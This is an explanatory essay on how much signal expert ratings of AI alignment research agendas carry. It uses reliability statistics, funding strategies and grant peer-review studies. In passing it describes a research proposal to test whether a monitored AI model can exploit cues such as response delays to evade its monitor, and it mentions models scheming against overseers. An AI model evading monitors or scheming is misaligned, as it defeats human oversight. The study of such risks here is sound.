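# How much signal expert judgments of alignment research agendas carry

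## How to tell signal from noise in expert ratings

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even when the systems become too capable for anyone to check all their work. Nobody knows which approach will succeed, and researchers are pursuing many. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field by the research firm Arb Research, describes several dozen. In interpretability, researchers try to break a trained model into components and work out what each one computes. In debate, AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one. In chain-of-thought monitoring, the reasoning that a model writes out is checked for signs of deception. Agent foundations is closer to mathematics and philosophy, and its researchers look for exact definitions of ideas such as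 agency and optimization.

Suppose a funder has $10 million and a list of ten alignment approaches. No experiment ranks them, so the funder asks several experts to score each one from 1 to 5. One expert gives interpretability a 5 and debate a 2, and another gives the reverse. The funder could fund the approach with the highest average, ignore the scores and split the money equally, or do something in between.

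In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 experts to score areas of AI reliability and security research on two questions: whether solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would buy real progress. Agreement varied between areas, even within one field. In interpretability, the experts largely agreed about validating and applying methods but disagreed about feature and circuit analysis.

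The items in such a table are research agendas, or pieces of them. An agenda is a line of work that people pursue over years with a shared idea of how it would make AI safer. A proposal is a plan for one project within an agenda, usually lasting months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected researchers' preferences between proposals. One of these proposals is to test whether an AI model running inside monitoring software can pick up clues, such as delays in the system's responses, that would help it get past the monitor. It specifies a coding task for the test and the quantity to measure. Most research on how far reviewers agree concerns proposals, but the funder's largest decision concerns agendas, and reviewers need not agree about agendas to the same extent.

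### A rating as quality plus error

The usual model comes from the theory of psychological tests. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, sets it out for any case where several people score the same things: each observed score is a "true score" plus an error. For research ratings the name "true score" is misleading, because it covers only what the raters have in common. "Agreed quality" is safer:

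rating = agreed quality + rater error

Agreed quality is the average score an agenda would get from a very large pool of similar experts. Rater error is the difference between one expert's score and that average. When Baig and colleagues had researchers talk through their disagreements, some had carelessly misread the proposal, while others held different views about whether a technique would work. Such differences of view also count as error here because another expert would not reproduce the score, even though the dissenting expert may be right and the pool wrong.

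If the two parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Reliability, r, is the share that comes from the things rated:

r = agreed-quality variance / (agreed-quality variance + rater-error variance)

The value of r runs from 0, where the scores reflect only who gave them, to 1, where every expert gives the same scores. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first variance divided by the second, which equals r/(1 − r).

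If the agreed quality of the agendas on a list has a standard deviation of half a point on the five-point scale, its variance is 0.25. If individual experts' ratings deviate from agreed quality with a standard deviation of one point, that variance is 1.0. Then r = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which means a fifth of the variation in the table comes from differences between agendas and the rest comes from the experts. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25/1.0 = 0.25.

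Nobody observes agreed quality directly, but we can measure its variance by comparing experts' scores. When two experts score independently, their scores share only the agreed part, so under this model the correlation between the scores equals r.

Some experts score more harshly than others. If every expert scores every agenda, this doesn't affect the comparison between agendas, because a harsh expert lowers all the scores equally. But in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, respondents scored only the areas they felt qualified to judge, so a harsh respondent lowered the scores of some areas and not others, which added noise to the ranking.

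Studies usually report r as an intraclass correlation, which uses the table of scores to estimate the share of the variance that raters agree on. There are several versions, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all of them. If the "consistency" figure is well above the "absolute agreement" figure, that suggests some raters score systematically higher than others. Another common statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is one minus the ratio of the raters' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be calculated even when some scores are missing.

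### Averaging several experts

A reliability of 0.2 describes one expert. Averaging k experts leaves agreed quality where it was and divides the error variance by k, provided their errors are independent. The reliability of the average follows from that, and psychologists call the result the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and four experts, this gives a reliability of 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. The variances give the same answer, because averaging four ratings cuts the error variance from 1.0 to 0.25, which equals the variance in agreed quality. So a funder can fairly cheaply get a moderately reliable average from experts whose individual ratings are unreliable.

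The main weakness of expert ratings is that they aren't fully independent. Experts who trained under the same mentor, or who recently read the same critique of an agenda, will tend to err in the same direction, so ten of their ratings carry less information than ten independent ones.

### Pairwise agreement

Some studies skip correlations and report how often two raters prefer the same item of a pair. Chance gives 50%, so 60% is much less impressive than it sounds. To compare these studies with the others, a reader needs a way from the correlation c between two raters to their pairwise agreement. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), it is

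pairwise agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, brought in a conversion of this kind so that readers without statistics could make sense of a correlation. The derivation is short. A statistic named Kendall's tau is the probability that two raters put a random pair in the same order, minus the probability that they put it in opposite orders. For normally distributed scores, as *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) shows, tau equals (2/π)arcsin(c). Without ties the two probabilities sum to one, so the first of them is (1 + tau)/2, which is the formula above.

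A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 56% pairwise agreement, 0.5 to 67% and 0.8 to 80%. The formula c = sin(π(p − 1/2)) converts pairwise agreement p back to a correlation c, so two raters who agree on 60% of pairs have a correlation of about 0.31.

The conversion holds for pairs drawn at random. Researchers often keep only the pairs where one item looks clearly better, which raises agreement without making the raters better judges. Baig and colleagues did this deliberately to get a test set with dependable answers. They kept pairs that a confident rater had scored at least two points apart, so the formula doesn't apply directly to their agreement figure for those pairs. Ties are a smaller problem, because they are common on a five-point scale but impossible under a true normal distribution.

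Pairwise agreement avoids one standard criticism of percent agreement. Hallgren warns that two raters who each label a random tenth of cases "depressed" will agree 82% of the time by chance. When raters must choose between two items shown in random order, guessing always gives 50% agreement, so readers know what chance level to compare a result against.

Agreement of 56% between two experts sounds like a reason to throw the table away. But both experts err, and their errors count twice in that figure. The correlation between a single expert and agreed quality is the square root of r, here 0.45, and putting that into the same formula gives 65%. Averages do better still:

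| Experts averaged | Reliability | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of putting two random agendas in the order of their agreed quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 2 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 4 | 85% |

Each doubling of the panel doubles the signal-to-noise ratio and, over this range, buys about five percentage points of correct ordering.

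### Experts can agree and be wrong

The discussion so far concerns the quality that raters agree on, but a funder wants research that actually makes AI safer. Validity is the correlation between what the raters agree on and the true value of the research. Hallgren strictly separates validity from reliability because raters can give nearly identical scores on an instrument that fails to measure what it should.

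In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that averaging twelve underwriters' assessments of one risk removes the noise but not the bias. (Strictly, averaging twelve independent assessments cuts the error variance to a twelfth.) In the rating model, a mistake that all the experts share is part of agreed quality, so averaging can't remove it. Such a mistake doesn't affect how a budget is divided if it raises every agenda's rating by the same amount, but it does harm if it favors some agendas over others. For example, if alignment researchers as a group overrated work that yields a publishable result within a year, they could agree perfectly and still fund the wrong agendas.

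If rater error is unrelated to true value, the correlation between an average rating and true value is validity times the square root of the average's reliability. With a validity of 0.5, this correlation is 0.35 for the panel of four from the table and rises toward a limit of 0.5 as the panel grows.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that the officials who run grant programs may deliberately pick reviewers with different expertise, which lowers agreement and may improve the decision. If one reviewer judges the mathematics and another the engineering, their scores will differ, but the differences hold some real information, and the average may track true value better than the reliability figure (r) suggests. A low r is therefore weaker evidence against a panel of complementary specialists than against a panel of interchangeable ones.

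A funder can estimate the ratings' reliability from the table alone, but to estimate their validity, the funder needs outcomes to compare them with, and alignment has few. Baig and colleagues note that much of the research is about risks from future AI systems, and there is no ground truth yet to check it against.

### Lists of similar quality

The reliability of ratings depends on both the raters and the list of items they rate. Hallgren gives the example of coders who score therapists' empathy from 1 to 5. When the therapists come from a community clinic, the scores span the whole scale and agreement is good. The same coders, using the same scale, give nearly all therapists from a university clinic a 4 or a 5, because those therapists are all highly trained in empathy. Agreement is then low, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

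If the funder in the worked example first removes the weak agendas, the variance in agreed quality falls from 0.25 to 0.05, while rater error stays at 1.0. Reliability then drops from 0.2 to just under 0.05, and two experts agree on between 51% and 52% of pairs. Someone who saw only the ratings of this shortlist would conclude that the experts were guessing, even though they are exactly as accurate as before.

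Erosheva and colleagues found this pattern in real grant reviews. Reviewers' agreement was clearly above zero across all the applications, but the estimate fell to zero among the best ones. They also point out that with only two or three reviewers per application, standard methods can return an estimate of exactly zero when the true figure is higher. They conclude that a zero estimate from a narrow set of applications does not show that review is arbitrary.

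That defense of the reviewers is right, but it helps a funder less. A funder needs to know how reliable the ratings are for its own list, and established agendas probably vary little in quality, because capable people have chosen to spend years on each one. A rough estimate of reliability for a new list keeps the error variance from the old list and substitutes the new list's variance in agreed quality. This assumes that experts err by about as much on both lists. When the agendas are close in value, though, a funder loses little by picking the wrong one.

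### The equal split

The simplest way to divide the budget without using the ratings is an equal split, also called 1/N, in which each of ten agendas would get $1 million. No expert's error can affect it. If r is zero, the table gives no reason to do anything else. If reliability and validity are both high, an equal split ignores much of what the experts know. For cases in between, a tilted split gives every agenda something and the higher-rated ones more, after shrinkage (pulling each score toward the average in proportion to how unreliable it is).

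An equal split still depends on the judgment of whoever writes the list of agendas. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has more than ten entries under interpretability and one for debate. Splitting money equally across those entries would give interpretability more than ten times as much as debate, while a list with one entry for each would give them the same amount.

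## Four views on how far to trust the ratings

A funder with a table of noisy scores has several defensible ways to use it. It could ignore the scores and spread the money evenly, or average them and give more to the agendas that scored well. It could back whatever one well-informed person finds most exciting, or wait to average the scores until it knows why the experts disagree. All four have defenders, though many of them were writing about philanthropy or journal refereeing, not alignment.

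### Nobody knows what will work, so spread the money

The case for an even spread starts from doubts about reviewers. *Peer review is random*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, calls publication in prestigious journals "a pretty random process" because referees agree so little about the same paper. In *The present and future of peer review*, Aczel and colleagues (2025) describe the reliability of peer review as low, say that studies have also cast doubt on its validity, and mention biases for and against particular research topics. Rating an alignment agenda ought to be harder than refereeing a finished paper, because the expert has to guess at work that other people will do over several years.

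Adam Shimi, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued for more varied approaches to alignment in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). None of the existing approaches looked to Shimi like a full solution, and Shimi argued that many important discoveries came from people who approached a problem in different ways and each found some of the evidence. But newcomers to alignment were learning the field from a few established researchers and adopting their mentors' view of the problem, so the field could gain many researchers and few new ideas. If Shimi is right, the ratings are also less reliable, because they come from people with the same few mentors.

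In another post, *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, Shimi draws his main examples from the historian of science Hasok Chang. Nineteenth-century chemists passed an electric current through water and got hydrogen at one electrode and oxygen at the other, several inches away. If the current was breaking up water molecules, both gases should have appeared in the same place. Johann Ritter concluded that water was an element, which combined with positive electricity to make oxygen and with negative electricity to make hydrogen. Others proposed that the electricity carried one of the gases invisibly across the water, or that chains of water molecules passed particles from one electrode to the other. Ritter's opponents suppressed his theory, but otherwise chemists tolerated the rival accounts and kept working. Chang argues that this proved useful later, when Svante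 Arrhenius drew on three competing systems for a new theory of ions.

Chemists faced a similar circular problem with the formula of water. They could measure that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen, but they needed the atomic weights to work out the formula and the formula to work out the atomic weights. Different groups got around this with different assumptions, some starting from weights and others from gas volumes or from which elements could replace one another in a compound. By the 1860s chemists had reached a consensus.

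Shimi doesn't think a variety of approaches always helps. Newtonian mechanics got very far with one approach, and so did comparative linguistics, in which scholars reconstruct lost parent languages. Several approaches are worth running when the useful evidence lies in several places. Shimi also warns against variety in the problem itself, because researchers with a choice of problems tend to choose easy ones, and a field that has to solve one particular problem can't allow that.

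This warning is a reason not to split funding equally, since an equal split gives an agenda the same money whether or not it bears on the hard part of alignment. Chang's history also supports a weaker policy than equal shares, because the rival systems only had to survive, and an agenda might survive on 3% of a budget.

Variety is also hard to produce deliberately. In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, a three-month incubator for researchers who would develop radically new agendas. *What I Learned Running Refine* describes the pilot as a failure on that measure, because none of the five participants had such an agenda by the end. Shimi blamed this partly on advertising through effective altruist and rationalist websites, which drew similar people, and planned no further cohorts. By then Shimi also doubted the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out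 what would actually solve alignment.

A simpler argument for equal shares doesn't depend on history. If a funder can't tell ten agendas apart, each has the same expected value. If the first million also does more good in any agenda than the second, an equal split is best. (Funding lotteries, which draw winners at random from the applications that pass a first check, rest on a similar doubt about reviewers.) The argument strictly requires that the ratings carry no information, but a little information justifies only a small departure from equal shares.

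### Pool the ratings and tilt the budget

Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, called agreement between reviewers poor but still wanted to keep using reviewers. The paper's recommendations included having at least three independent referees for each submission. A commentator from the US Department of Veterans Affairs replied that its medical research program already used four, two of them outside specialists and two members of the review board. Each writes a review, and the board then debates all four and agrees on a joint evaluation. The commentator conceded that this process can't distinguish small differences in excellence, but considered it a practical way to weigh four opinions.

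The sociologist Lowell Hargens, another of Cicchetti's commentators, objected that people who complain about low agreement often mistake the reliability of one referee for that of the whole process. Editors combine several reviews, and many ask for a third when the first two conflict. A funder could likewise collect extra ratings for agendas that experts dispute, instead of giving every agenda the same number of raters.

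After pooling the ratings, the funder discounts them by moving each agenda's average toward the mean score on the list. Suppose the average of four experts has a reliability of 0.5, as in the earlier table, and the mean score is 3.0. An agenda that averages 4.2 moves halfway back to the mean, to 3.6, and one that averages 2.0 moves up to 2.5. With a reliability of 0.2, the same two agendas would end up at 3.24 and 2.8. With a reliability of zero, every agenda would end up at 3.0 and the funder would return to splitting the money equally. Bayesian ranking methods make the same correction formally.

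The main attraction of pooling is that a funder doesn't have to decide in advance whether experts know much. It can estimate how reliable their ratings are and use that estimate to decide how far to tilt funding toward highly rated agendas.

Like averaging, the discount doesn't correct mistakes the experts share. It also gives the funder a score rather than an estimate of the good done. A step from 3 to 4 on an expert's scale might mean 10% more progress for the money or ten times as much, and the funder should favor the higher-rated agenda far more strongly in the second case.

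### Follow even a weak hint, because the best agendas are far better

Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Hits-based giving* how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker he co-founded, chose grants. He argued that philanthropic projects often differ enormously in how much good they do. A small number of huge successes may produce most of the good and make up for many failures. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much as one that is certain to prevent 500, so a funder should be willing to back projects that will probably fail.

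One of Karnofsky's examples is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Another is Katharine McCormick, who alone paid for the crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky thinks private donors are well placed to take such risks because they don't need to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide audience.

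The same arithmetic can make a weak hint valuable. One of the funder's ten agendas might yield 100 units of progress per $1 million and the other nine 1 unit each, and an adviser might have a 20% chance of naming the best one, twice that of a random guess. If returns don't diminish, an equal split of $10 million yields 109 units. Putting everything on the adviser's choice yields 208 units on average, although four times out of five it yields only 10. If the best agenda were only twice as good as the others, the equal split would yield 11 units and the adviser's choice 12 on average, so the hint would hardly matter.

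Karnofsky would rather leave most of a funding decision to the person who knows the cause best than rely on an average of experts' opinions. If an idea fits expert consensus, other funders have probably noticed it already. And a decision that many people with different perspectives reach by compromise will probably be reasonable but is unlikely to have an extraordinary upside. Karnofsky's ideal case is a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply and is very excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate.

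Karnofsky still wants to know what experts think, and considers it a bad sign if no expert agrees with a grant. The people deciding should also have studied the objections, and should ask how much damage the project could do if it is misguided.

The essay's examples don't show that this method finds hits. We remember them because they worked, and Karnofsky doesn't list unpopular ideas that failed despite backing from equally confident donors. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to get it done. Karnofsky himself says that hits are probably hard to predict.

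The essay also claims both that agendas are very unequal and that one enthusiast's hint is more informative than a panel's average. A funder can accept the first claim without the second. If agendas are very unequal, an informative hint is valuable whoever it comes from, including a panel.

Large differences in value between agendas change how a funder should read a panel's scores. Suppose a 5 stands for 100 units of progress, a 3 for 10 and a 1 for 1. An agenda with scores of 5 and 1 has the same average score as an agenda with two 3s, but its average value is about 50 units instead of 10. If the scores reflect what the experts know, the agenda with split scores is the better bet. If the 5 is mostly noise, its advantage shrinks or disappears.

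### Find out why the experts disagree

The standard analysis of reviewers' scores treats disagreement as error. It assumes that every submission has one underlying quality, which all the reviewers are trying to measure. The philosopher Carole Lee rejects this assumption in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012). Lee argues that reviewers can disagree for good reasons, and that nobody knows how much of the measured disagreement is of this kind.

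Some of the disagreement between reviewers arises because editors pick reviewers with different expertise, a point Lee takes from Hargens and Jerald Herting, who made it in 1990. Erosheva and colleagues noted the same of grant programs. Hargens repeated the point in the commentary on Cicchetti and added that some editors deliberately ask members of rival schools to review. If editors always did so, and most submissions were controversial, referees' scores might even be negatively correlated.

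The psychologist Charles Kiesler, a former journal editor, wrote in the same discussion that a high correlation between reviewers "should neither be expected nor desired". He sometimes sent a manuscript to one reviewer who agreed with its theoretical orientation and another who argued strongly against it, to see the best and worst anyone could say about the paper.

Lee argues that two reviewers can also disagree more directly, when both want novelty but differ on whether a project is novel. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn observed something similar in scientists, who can agree that accuracy is important and still disagree about which theory is more accurate because they care about different phenomena. Lee finds such disagreement reasonable when a field is divided between theories that each have their own successes and failures, and leaves the question open for settled fields. Alignment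 looks more like a divided field, since it has several dozen approaches and no accepted test of success.

Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness*, also concludes that low agreement is not damning for peer review. But if the differences between reviewers are informative, a funder loses information by averaging their ratings. The blog post *Peer review agreement* concludes from Lee's work that reviewers should discuss their differences before anyone turns their assessments into numbers. In a later paper, *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015), Lee describes a bias that arises earlier, when a single reviewer combines several criteria into one score. Two experts who agree about an agenda's rigor and its importance could still give it different scores because they weigh the two differently.

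Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe three competing ideas of what "AI alignment" means. Some researchers use the term for systems that reliably do what their developers or users want. Others are concerned with harmful social trends, such as discrimination or polarization, that AI systems might create or worsen. A third group fears that future systems will pursue their own goals against human interests, and uses "alignment" to mean avoiding a takeover.

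These aims can conflict. Getting language models to make fewer false statements would help against misinformation, but a researcher who worries about takeover may object that it also makes models more competent, and so perhaps better at scheming against their overseers. An expert concerned with misinformation could give the project a 5 and one concerned with takeover could give it a 1 without either being careless, and the average of 3 would describe neither expert's opinion.

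Jha and colleagues don't think the dispute is only about values. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer other aims must find one implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. That doesn't always follow, because someone could think a takeover possible and still care more about the people whom AI systems are harming now. Where the disagreement is about facts, a funder can look at the evidence and form its own view.

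They recommend that major conferences sort alignment papers by subarea and build a separate pool of reviewers for each. Separate pools could reveal agreement that a mixed panel hides. In the earlier example, agreed quality made up 0.25 of the ratings' total variance of 1.25, and the rest was rater error. Suppose half of that error comes from a split between two equally large camps with opposite assumptions. Two experts from the same camp then share 0.75 of the 1.25, so their scores correlate at 0.6, while scores from opposite camps correlate at −0.2. Random pairs still average 0.2, so the overall reliability doesn't reveal the split. Detecting it requires comparing agreement within the camps with agreement between them.

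A funder who found this pattern could decide how much weight each camp's assumptions deserve and then follow the ratings within each camp. The weights would still be a matter of judgment, and members of a camp can all make the same mistake. Some disagreements also have no good reason behind them, as the misread proposals in Baig and colleagues' study show. The camps may agree on some projects, since Jha and colleagues expect work such as filtering training data to serve several aims at once.

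Lee acknowledges that even reasonable disagreement can produce arbitrary decisions, because the outcome depends on which reviewers a project happens to get. Hargens and Herting saw some protection against this in fields with many prestigious journals, where authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Having several independent funders would likewise let alignment researchers take a rejected proposal to another funder.

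### What would decide between the views

Agreement among experts is the easiest thing to check. If a panel's average is at least moderately reliable, pooling the ratings makes sense. If agreement is close to zero, the case for an equal split is strong, unless the experts agree within camps and disagree between them. In that case the funder should examine the camps' assumptions before averaging. Hits-based giving needs the least agreement, since Karnofsky asks only that some experts see the promise.

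Giving more money to the agendas experts agree on helps only if those agendas are more valuable than the rest. If they are not, equal shares would be the safer choice. Pooling depends more than the other approaches on agreement being a sign of value. A panel's failure is no evidence that any particular person would do better, though a supporter of hits-based giving might prefer to trust one exceptional judge.

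The case for pooling is stronger when funders can raise the signal cheaply, because one that can double its panel for a tiny part of the budget should try that before giving up on ratings. But if new raters mostly repeat the errors of the old ones, a larger panel won't help much, and the argument for equal shares gets stronger. Discussion among the experts supports Lee's approach if it uncovers the assumptions behind their scores. If it mainly pushes them toward a compromise, Karnofsky has reason to expect that they will drop the best bets.

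Large differences in value between agendas favor hits-based giving and make it worth finding out why experts disagree, because one camp may have seen something important. If the agendas are nearly equal in value, any division that covers them all will do about as well as another, so a funder might as well divide the money equally and save the experts' time.

Rapidly diminishing returns can overturn that conclusion about large differences. In the example with one agenda a hundred times better than the others, following the adviser nearly doubled the expected result, but only because the tenth million did as much good as the first. If progress instead grows with the square root of spending, four times the money buys twice the progress. Putting all $10 million on the adviser's choice then yields 66 units on average, while an equal split still yields 109. Giving $3.7 million to the adviser's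 choice and $0.7 million to each of the other nine yields 114.

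## How far reviewers of grants and papers agree

Funders and conferences routinely collect several independent scores for each application or paper, so researchers have far more data on reviewers of grants and papers than on people who rate research agendas. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), comes from Norway and began with 134,991 reviews from four funders: the national research council, the Norwegian Cancer Society and two smaller foundations. Of these reviews, 89,284 were usable, covering 24,690 applications, each scored from 1 to 7. The researchers published their questions and methods before running the analysis.

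The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. The funders averaged about 3.5 to 5 reviews per application, which raised the reliability of the mean score to between 0.50 and 0.65. They would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

Differences in how harsh reviewers are explain very little of their disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's general severity, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of it depended on how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the team had predicted they would agree more. Specialists may notice problems of method that informed people disagree about, or funders may send them the most complex applications. Seniority seems to matter little. *Distributed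 Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), a study of how proposals for time on the ALMA radio telescope are reviewed, reports that reviewers' career stage changed their pairwise agreement by less than 1%.

Older studies of other funders give similar figures. Erosheva and colleagues list several, including one of 8,329 applications to the Austrian Science Fund, where a single reviewer's reliability was 0.26. At the Australian Research Council it was between 0.15 and 0.17, though the council had already screened out about the weakest fifth of applications. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) mentions a British funder with coefficients below 0.20.

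*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who assess each proposal for this large EU research grant program, but it measured agreement by how far the experts' scores lay from their average. A funder choosing between applications needs to know the reliability, because the distance from the average can be small simply because every proposal gets a similar score. This happened at one of the Norwegian foundations, Dam, whose reviewers had both the smallest average distance of the four funders (0.54 points) and the lowest reliability (0.18). At another, the Kavli Trust, reviewers were a full point away from the average, but reliability was higher (0.26) because the applications' scores were much more spread out.

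Schmaling and Gallo gave 605 experienced reviewers short written assessments of imaginary medical research applications and asked them for scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). When the assessment listed no weaknesses, 55% of reviewers gave the same overall score. When it described both the method and the lead scientist as risky, only 29% gave the most common score. Everyone who scored a given assessment had read nearly identical text, so they must have disagreed about how much the weaknesses mattered, not about whether there were any.

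Two weeks later, 83 of these reviewers scored the same assessments again. For the flawless application, about 60% of the variance between reviewers' overall scores persisted, so most of their disagreement reflected lasting differences in opinion or in how harshly they scored. For the application with only a risky method, none of the variance persisted, though only 26 reviewers rescored it. Carole Lee's argument that reviewers can disagree for good reasons fits the lasting differences much better than those that disappeared within two weeks.

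### Two experiments with NIH applications

The most pessimistic results come from the United States, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most academic medical research through a grant called the R01. Three reviewers usually score each application from 1 to 9, and a panel then discusses the better-scoring half. NIH doesn't release records of real reviews for study, according to UW–Madison's 2018 announcement of an experiment by its researcher Elizabeth Pier and colleagues. Pier's team therefore recruited experienced scientists and set up mock panels.

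The New York Times' *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas* (2018) reports that all 25 applications had won money from the National Cancer Institute, which was funding only about one application in ten. Sixteen had succeeded at the first attempt and nine after resubmission. Forty-three reviewers produced 83 ratings, a little over three per application. The estimated reliability was zero, meaning that two scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different ones. Nor did the reviewers prefer the applications that had succeeded at the first attempt. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

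Pier's team also counted the strengths and weaknesses in the written critiques. Reviewers had no common way of turning these into a score, so two reviewers could list the same weaknesses and give a 2 and a 4.

The reliability estimate of zero is imprecise because it comes from only 83 ratings. Erosheva and colleagues give its 95% confidence interval as 0 to 0.14, so the experiment rules out a reliability of 0.3 for these applications but not one of 0.1.

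*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used much better data, from an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 R01 applications. Each application therefore had about 26 reviewers. NIH had funded half of the applications at the first attempt and the other half only after revision, but the reviewers saw the original versions of them all. The experimenters replaced all the names with invented ones and discarded the reviews of 34 further scientists who noticed that the names were fake.

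Forscher and colleagues estimated that an average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2 and that raising it to 0.5 would take twelve. To find the reliability of one reviewer, we can run the Spearman-Brown formula backward. If R is the reliability of an average of k reviewers, then

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With three reviewers this gives 0.2/2.6, and with twelve it gives 0.5/6.5, both about 0.077. Two reviewers whose scores correlate that weakly agree on which of two random applications is better about 52% of the time.

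Agreement also depended on what reviewers were scoring. NIH asks them to score five criteria separately, including "significance", the importance of the project. Forscher and colleagues calculated that reaching a reliability of 0.5 on significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers, depending on whether only the ranking matters. This implies a reliability of about 0.05 for a single reviewer. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently whether or not it identifies good science.

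### Does a narrow range of quality explain the low figures?

Erosheva and colleagues replied to Pier's result, and in particular to people who cited it as proof that peer review is arbitrary. They attribute the result to range restriction, because Pier's team had asked reviewers to distinguish between applications that were all excellent.

Scores from two review systems that cover both strong and weak applications show how much this matters. One set held 2,076 R01 applications to NIH, and the other held 72 applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed for a biomedical program. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34 in the NIH data and 0.37 in the smaller set. The reliability of three reviewers' average score was 0.61 and 0.64, respectively. These figures are good by the usual standards, and they come from scores that reviewers gave before any panel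 discussion.

Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by average score and recalculated the reliability for the best ones alone. In the NIH data, the estimate fell to exactly zero once they kept fewer than 69% of the applications. When they kept only the weakest applications instead, it fell to zero at fewer than about 45%. Reviewers were therefore better at telling bad applications from mediocre ones than at ranking good ones. Erosheva and colleagues add that NIH asks reviewers to score each application on a scale that covers everything NIH might receive. Reviewers therefore have little reason to make fine distinctions at the top, but might manage them if asked to rank the best ten.

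Small panels make a false estimate of zero agreement more likely. With only three reviewers per application, the average scores can by chance vary less across applications than reviewer error alone would lead us to expect, and the usual method then estimates agreement as zero.

The reply is correct in principle, but the demonstration exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to select the best applications and to measure agreement about them. Selecting by average score reduces the differences between averages but not the disagreement among reviewers. If quality and error both follow a bell curve and reliability starts at NIH's 0.34, keeping the top 70% lowers the estimate to about 0.08. If new reviewers scored the same top 70%, the estimate would be about 0.26, because some applications were in that group only because the first reviewers happened to score them too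 high.

Pier's team did use new reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues estimated that its applications were in roughly the top 18%. In the same bell-curve model, the reliability for new reviewers depends on how accurately NIH had chosen that 18%. If NIH had chosen perfectly, the applications would be very similar and reliability would fall from 0.34 to about 0.10. If NIH had relied on an average of three noisy reviewers, the applications would vary more and reliability would be about 0.21. Pier's confidence interval includes 0.10 but not 0.21. Range restriction can therefore explain most of the result if NIH's selection was accurate, and the small sample can explain the rest.

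Range restriction explains the result of the 412-scientist experiment less well. Its applications had a much wider range, since NIH had given the funded half an average score of 1.9 and the unfunded half 3.9. For range restriction alone to lower reliability from 0.34 to 0.077, the variance in the applications' quality would have to be about a sixth of that in NIH's full pool. Picking the best tenth of all applications without error would leave roughly that much variance, but NIH had turned down half of the experiment's applications when it first reviewed them.

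The sample does lack the bottom of the pool. NIH publishes information only about projects it funds, so the researchers could approach only scientists who eventually won a grant. NIH panels normally discuss about half of the applications they receive, and only four of these 48 had gone undiscussed. The gap of two points between the halves also overstates their difference in quality, because some applications will have done badly the first time through bad luck. The reviewers may have erred more than NIH's usual ones too, as they had only invented names to go on and no real meeting to prepare for. (The researchers told them to expect a conference call that never took place.)

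The figure of 0.077 is probably too low for a full pool of applications. It is still evidence against treating 0.34 as typical, because a funder's real list may resemble these 48 applications more than everything NIH receives.

Reviewers can agree more often on whether to fund weak applications without scoring them more alike. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the best. Part of that gap comes from the cutoff. If most scores fall on the "no" side of a strict threshold, two reviewers will often both say no by chance. The reviewers' actual scores differed more for the poorer applications.

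### Two committees judge the same work

The direct way to test funding decisions is to make them twice. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half of which the foundation had funded. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for coin tosses. Cicchetti (1991) estimated the reliability of a single reviewer for 150 of the foundation's proposals at between 0.18 and 0.37.

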